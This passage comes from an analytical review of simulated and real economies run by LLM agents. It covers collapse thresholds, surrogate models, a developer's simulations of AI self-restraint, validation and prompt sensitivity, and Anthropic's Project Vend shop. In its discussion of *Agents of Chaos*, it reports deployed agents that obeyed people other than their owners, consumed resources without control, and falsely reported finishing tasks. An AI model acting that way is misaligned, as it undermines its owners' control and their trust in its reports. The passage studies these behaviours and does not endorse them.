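Slow recovery also means that mapping the boundary takes a lot of computing time, because simulations near it take longest to settle. For Mark I, the older version of Mark-0, Gualdi and colleagues discarded the first 50,000 steps and averaged over the next 100,000. At a quarter of a year per step, the discarded part alone covers 12,500 simulated years, yet the slowest collapses near the boundary still hadn't finished. On the stable side, halving the size of firms' price and output adjustments also roughly doubles the time to settle.

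Starting the same economy from opposite conditions, such as 95% and 5% employment, tests whether the starting point matters. If both runs end at the same level of employment, it probably doesn't. If they end at different levels, the runs may be too short, or the economy may have two lasting outcomes. Starting every run from the same point would hide the second possibility.

Mark-0's phase diagram hardly depends on the number of firms, and without a debt limit even a single firm produces a similar diagram. Groups of LLM agents can be more sensitive to their size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied a coordination game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) and found that group size changed the outcome in a non-linear way that depended on the model. Above a critical size, the simulations converged to predictable outcomes.

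*Indirect tipping* (2026) examined how large a committed minority must be to replace an established convention. The required size could vary substantially from run to run in small populations but was well defined in large ones. Both studies concern conventions, not trade, but they are a reason to be cautious about tipping points in markets of five LLM firms.

### Cheaper stand-ins for LLM agents

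Testing 200 settings of a simulated LLM market with 20 random seeds each takes 4,000 runs, which cost $180,000 at $45 a run. Researchers can instead use a surrogate, a cheaper model that approximates the simulation's results.

One kind of surrogate imitates the whole simulation by learning to predict its outcome from its parameters, as Arzamasov's random forest does. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) lists neural networks and Gaussian processes among the options. A Gaussian process also estimates the uncertainty in its predictions, which helps researchers choose the next full run. But, as Naumann-Woleske and colleagues point out, the modeller must decide beforehand which outcomes to predict. A surrogate trained to distinguish survival from bankruptcy would not reveal an unexpected cycle of crises.

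The other kind replaces each agent and keeps the market. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) did this with EconAgent, where households decide how much to work and consume. Itkin showed DeepSeek's language model thousands of household situations, recorded its decisions and fitted a 12-parameter formula to them. Three thousand decisions cost $0.44 and six thousand cost $0.67. After that, a laptop could run a society of any size without calling the language model again.

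Itkin first checked whether the published results depended on the agents' behaviour. EconAgent reproduces Okun's law, a link between unemployment and output, with a correlation of −0.918. Agents that decided whether to work by tossing a coin produced −0.998, because the number of people working almost entirely determines output in the simulation. Matching that result would therefore not test a surrogate. The link between unemployment and inflation was a better test. EconAgent's published correlation was −0.619, and the surrogate gave −0.665, with an uncertainty of 0.12, when DeepSeek had reasoned before answering. Related models gave −0.78 and −0.84, so the close match depended partly on the choice of model and prompt.

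The accuracy of such a surrogate depends on what each agent sees. If all agents react to the same economy-wide figure, such as inflation, individual errors average out, and the error becomes ten times smaller with a hundred times as many agents. If agents react to their own community or neighbours, the error can stop shrinking or even grow as agents are added. Firms in The Crash see only a sample of their rivals' prices, and Ng and Shen's traders deal only with neighbours, so a simple surrogate might work poorly in both markets.

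The study is a preprint by Itkin, an independent researcher. It covers eight LLM simulations, including epidemics and traffic congestion, but doesn't test whether surrogates reproduce a market collapse. That would be a harder test, because a formula fitted to decisions in ordinary months may be wrong about what a language model does when it has almost no cash left. Researchers would need to show the model such emergencies too.

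They could then use the surrogate to find the boundary and spend their remaining budget on full LLM runs on either side of it. Ten runs on each side would cost $900 at $45 a run. If all ten markets collapsed on the side the surrogate marks as safe, the surrogate would clearly be wrong there. If all ten survived, the true survival rate could still be as low as 74%.

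## What simulated thresholds say about real economies

*I ran 2,178 simulations on an autonomous AI economy* is the most direct attempt to turn simulated thresholds into a rule for real AI economies. It is a self-published post by an independent developer, swimmingkiim, and has not been peer reviewed. The developer was building a blockchain system for AI agents to trade on, and worried that agents competing to survive and accumulate capital would use up the network's limited resources.

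To test this, the developer wrote ten models in Python, ending with one in which a superintelligent AI emerges. They then varied how heavily the network fines deceptive behaviour, how quickly it can change its own rules, and an AI's ability to recognise the planet's limits and voluntarily slow its own computing (V_AI).

Collapse here means energy or other resources run out. Changes to the rules came too late to prevent it. Severe fines cut the survival rate from 95% to 54%, which the developer attributes to deflation. The system avoided collapse only when V_AI was at least 0.9. The developer concludes that automatic contracts and votes by the network's members can't govern a superintelligence, so the AI itself has to be altruistic.

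These results are hard to reconcile. If V_AI took eleven evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, only two would be 0.9 or higher, so no more than 18% of all runs could have survived. The 95% may come only from runs where V_AI was high, or 0.9 may be the point where survival became certain rather than possible.

The result about fines is plausible, since penalties also hurt honest traders in Ng and Shen's barter market. But if deflation caused the harm, the fines presumably took money out of circulation. Paying them to the victims of deception would keep that money in the economy and might remove most of the harm.

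### A threshold that fell from 0.9 to 0.167

In a later funding request on Manifund, a site where projects seek donors, the series has grown to 26 models, with more than 90,720 runs of 726 parameter combinations. V_AI now combines the incentive to cooperate, the point at which agents throttle themselves, and how much they value the future. About 80% of runs with a V_AI below 0.167 survived, and all runs at or above that value did.

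The old and new thresholds probably measure different things. V_AI originally meant only self-throttling, so 0.9 on the old scale has no fixed equivalent on the new one. The old threshold separated collapse from survival, while the new one separates markets that usually survived in these runs from markets that always did.

The numbers of runs and settings suggest how the simulations were designed, though this would need checking against the code. The later version's 726 settings may combine six values of one parameter with eleven values of each of two others, since 6 × 11 × 11 is 726. The first version's 2,178 runs are exactly three times 726, which suggests three runs per setting, too few to establish a survival rate. The later version averages about 125 runs per setting, which allows a much better estimate.

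The threshold of 0.167 is also close to 1/6, so it may just reflect the spacing of the values tested. If it was the lowest value tested above zero, the real boundary could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.167, and even a gradual rise in survival would look like a sudden jump. But six evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 would be 0.2 apart, so the number may instead come from averaging V_AI's three components, since one at 0.5 and two at zero would give 0.167.

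The developer cites critical slowing down as confirmation because a variance rose from 0 to 0.24. But if a share p of runs survives, the variance of the yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0 when every run survives and 0.24 when 60% do. If the figure measures survival, it shows only that some runs failed, not that markets recovered more slowly from disturbances. It also doesn't match the reported 80% survival rate, which would give a variance of 0.16.

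### Restraint as an assumption

The lake from the fishing example shows how a model can produce either threshold without any discovery about AI. The lake regrows by at most 10 units a round. Suppose the agents together want D units a round, and restraint v reduces their harvest to D(1 − v). From a full lake, they can continue forever only if

D(1 − v) ≤ 10, or v ≥ 1 − 10/D

Restraint prevents exhaustion here by definition, and the threshold depends on how much the modeller makes the agents want. It is 0.167 if they want 12 units and 0.9 if they want 100.

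The developer's models are more complicated and may not follow this formula. But they share its central feature, since V_AI includes agents limiting their own use of resources and collapse means that resources run out. The claim that enough restraint prevents exhaustion is therefore mostly an assumption rather than a finding. A simulation could instead test whether agents develop restraint on their own. In GovSim, for example, language models chose their own harvests, so the researchers could measure restraint as an outcome.

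The series has begun to address this question. Exploitation rose by 7.4% when rewards were proportional to what agents took, but fell by 3.4% when each additional unit earned sufficiently less than the one before. This result is more informative than the threshold because the agents changed their behaviour in response to incentives. However, it first appeared in the 26th model and may depend on that model's details. The funding request also describes as unverified the idea that individual agents could internalise restraint.

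In the simulation, the system also survives with 75% free-riders as long as the average V_AI is at least 0.198. If the free-riders have no restraint, the remaining quarter must average 0.79 to reach that threshold. Universal compliance may be unnecessary, but the agents that comply would have to give up far more than their share.

### Regulators that never succeed

The later version also finds that regulation after deployment never stabilised the system, even when regulators made up as much as 40% of the population. They acted after delays of 0, 5, 10 or 20 turns. The first version attributed the failure of governance to slowness, but regulation failed even with no delay, so slowness can't be the whole explanation.

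The way the developer modelled the regulators is a more likely cause. The lake's condition depends on how much agents take, whatever their motives, so if a voluntary cut in consumption is enough to save it, an enforced cut of the same size is too. Regulators that fail every time must lack the power to impose such a cut, act only after the damage is irreversible, or cause some other harm that outweighs the benefit. The result is weak evidence about regulators with better tools. In the Cournot market, for instance, enforced penalties prevented most of the severe collusion.

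The developer's own trading system includes an enforced limit of this kind. HN Showcase's *Nexus* describes a mechanism that automatically makes trading harder when transaction volume passes a threshold, like a circuit breaker on a stock exchange. Adding this mechanism to the simulation would be useful for comparing it with voluntary restraint.

The funding request cites two other works as support. One is *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with LLM agents that had email accounts, file systems and persistent memory. The eleven case studies include agents that obeyed people other than their owners, consumed resources without control or reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. This is good evidence that deployed agents can behave badly, but the abstract doesn't mention markets, a threshold of restraint or tests of regulators. The study therefore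 supports the developer's worry but not the claim that regulation fails.

According to the funding request, the other work, by Pihlakas and colleagues, reached similar conclusions about homeostasis (keeping a quantity within a healthy range) and diminishing returns in the design of safe AI. If so, the two projects agree about how to design agents' goals, but that doesn't confirm a threshold of 0.167.

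Such numbers rarely carry over from one model to another. Springer Nature Communities' *When artificial agents begin to outperform us* describes a different simulation of cooperation, whose critical value is a resource availability of 6, in that model's own units. Nobody can measure either model's variable in a real economy, but researchers could estimate Mark-0's ratio of hiring speed to firing speed from employers' records. Its critical value would still depend on the rest of the model.

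### How researchers check LLM simulations

Simulations with language models have a broader problem with validation, which means checking that a model represents the real world well enough for its purpose. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents represent people. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether human judges or another language model found the agents believable. Another seven used other checks only as supporting evidence. Most studies drew their conclusions from a single run, and none did the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg consider necessary.

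Better data doesn't help if researchers check the wrong thing. Larooij and Törnberg use the standard of "operational validity", which requires a model to be accurate in the respects that matter for its purpose. They note that researchers who simulate social media want to know how an algorithm affects users, but often check whether the simulated posts read like real ones. Similarly, a study of price wars needs evidence that its simulated shopkeepers respond to a rival's price cut as real ones do, and gains little from showing that they chat convincingly.

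Larooij and Törnberg describe two ways older agent-based models could be useful. A modeller can calibrate a detailed model carefully against data, or build one simple enough to explain a mechanism found in many places. They doubt that LLM simulations suit either approach, because language models are hard to calibrate and too complicated to explain much. The objection about complexity doesn't apply to the stallholders or the yard-sale model, where anyone can follow each step. Those models are useful for showing how a market can fail, but they can't predict when one will.

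The review covers studies found by March 2025, but its criticism still applies. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes the validation of LLM simulations as "nascent" and cites evidence that simulated people tend to converge on an average persona. This is a particular problem for research on collapse, because uniform agents are more likely to act at the same time. Regmi and colleagues present the exact accounts of their 100-agent town as an answer to Larooij and Törnberg, but accurate bookkeeping doesn't show that the agents behave realistically.

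### Stand-ins for people and agents that will trade

Larooij and Törnberg included only studies that try to reproduce human behaviour. In many simulated AI economies, the agents instead represent the AI agents that may one day trade, so a difference from human behaviour is not necessarily an error. For example, in a Reddit simulation that Larooij and Törnberg discuss, LLM agents followed other users' early likes and dislikes more strongly than people do. A researcher studying human voters would have to correct this, but it would be a useful measurement for one who expects bots to do the voting.

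The two purposes call for different evidence:

| | The agent stands in for a person | The agent is the kind that will trade |
|---|---|---|
| What it has to match | People's decisions in the situation under study, including how much people differ | The deployed agent's model, instructions, tools and memory |
| Useful evidence | Experiments with people and records of what they did | Records of what deployed agents did in similar situations |
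| A new model behaves differently | At least one of the two models misrepresents people | Both results may be right, each for its own model |
| Rewording the prompt changes the result | The result may be an artefact | Deployed agents may differ in the same way, so the wording needs testing |

The second case requires testing the right kind of AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) reports on a fund-withdrawal game like the one the European Central Bank economists simulated. Agents that learned by reward behaved badly in it under uncertainty that, in theory, shouldn't have affected them. A regulator who tested only those agents could prepare for a panic that LLM investors would be less likely to cause.

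Even a perfect copy of a deployed agent isn't enough to predict a real market if the simulated market is unrealistic. The Crash can show how real language models set prices when their customers are simple programs, but a prediction would also require evidence about how real customers choose.

### The same instructions in a different layout

Results from LLM agents can change even when the instructions keep the same meaning. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. Both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

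Ye and colleagues described every agent as strategic and wanting to maximise its payoff. They laid out this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Agents based on GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek V3.2 would have concluded that the layout hardly matters.

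The researchers also had single agents play against a program that always cooperates. GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the paragraph. This is the largest possible gap, because cooperating against this program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. The agents with the table must have defected in almost every round, and those with the paragraph in almost none.

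Other changes mattered much less. When Ye and colleagues changed how the agents saw the history of the game, cooperation mostly shifted by less than 10 percentage points. Simulations aren't all equally fragile, and researchers can't tell which details matter without testing them. They also can't tell from a two-player game how large these effects would be in a market with many traders, where they might cancel out or reinforce one another.

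Ye and colleagues propose that stronger claims should pass stronger tests. A study that only suggests a possibility should at least hold up under another prompt, seed and model. A study that claims to explain a result should also vary the agents' memory and interaction rules. Policy advice requires the most testing. By this standard, the claim that regulation always fails needs far more support than it has. The developer repeated the threshold test with eight extreme sets of starting conditions, but that doesn't show whether different regulators would succeed.

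Sensitivity to layout is also a practical risk for agents that will trade in real markets. Two companies could give the same model equivalent instructions in different layouts and end up with one agent that cooperates and another that exploits its partners. An update to the model could also change an agent's behaviour even if its prompt stays the same, so a company that relies on a simulation would have to repeat it after each update.

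### Institutions that the simulations leave out

Most simulated markets lack institutions that affect whether a real one collapses. A bankrupt firm in The Crash never returns, whereas a real firm in trouble may borrow, renegotiate its debts or reorganise under court protection. If it closes, someone else may buy its equipment and reopen the business. In The Lemon Market, a buyer who discovers that a car was misdescribed can only vote the seller down, while a real buyer might be able to return the car or sue.

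Leaving out institutions can make a simulation too pessimistic or too optimistic. Lenders can keep a struggling firm in business, but they can demand repayment and force it to sell assets. Bankruptcy courts can preserve a good business, but they may be too slow for a market where agents trade every second. Institutions also change during a crisis, as when a government guarantees deposits or an exchange suspends trading, so a simulation with fixed rules can only show what happens without such interventions.

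### A real shop run by Claude

Field trials avoid some of these problems because the customers and institutions are real. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude had to choose products, keep them in stock and set prices. It could search the web and talk to customers on the company's Slack. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and said it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

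The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to The Decoder, the shop lost money, the agent had an "identity crisis", and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value. For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and added more agents, including one that acted as chief executive. It also installed a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic jokes that it expanded before the business could reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

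By the end of the second phase, the business was profitable and had few loss-making weeks, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's results. Legal problems and manipulation by customers remained. The improvement shows that evidence about AI shopkeepers can quickly become outdated. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from better models, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and organisation together and didn't keep a shop with the old setup for comparison.

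The Crash could not have reproduced how the shop lost money in the first phase, because its simulated buyers never haggle or invent reasons for a discount. Anthropic's employees caused much of the loss by manipulating the agent in these ways. Such manipulation might be less common in an ordinary shop, since staff at an AI company may enjoy testing what the agent will agree to. But an ordinary shop would also face people with more to gain from cheating it.

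The shop also had no rival AI seller, so it could not have got into a price war like the one in The Crash. Anthropic could cover the shop's losses, and the failure of an office kiosk would have had little effect on suppliers or lenders. Project Vend is therefore evidence about how one agent runs a business, not about whether a market of such agents would survive. *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026) counts the two phases of Project Vend and the later marketplace for employees' belongings as three trials with real goods and money. In the marketplace, many agents traded with one another, but they sold used belongings once and had no business to keep running.

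Researchers could test simulations against field trials by publishing predictions in advance. Andon Labs already runs real and simulated vending machines. Before opening a real shop, it could run the same model with the same instructions in simulation and publish the expected profit, prices and discounts. If the simulation predicted a steady profit but the real agent gave away its stock, the researchers would know to add more persuasive customers to the simulation.

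It would be unethical to let a real economy collapse to check a threshold, but researchers could test the steps that lead to collapse in a small real market. They could measure how far an AI seller cuts its price after a rival does, how much cash it keeps in reserve, and whether it stops selling at a loss. If those measurements differed from the simulated agents' behaviour, the researchers would have to rerun the simulation with the measured values to see whether the threshold moved.
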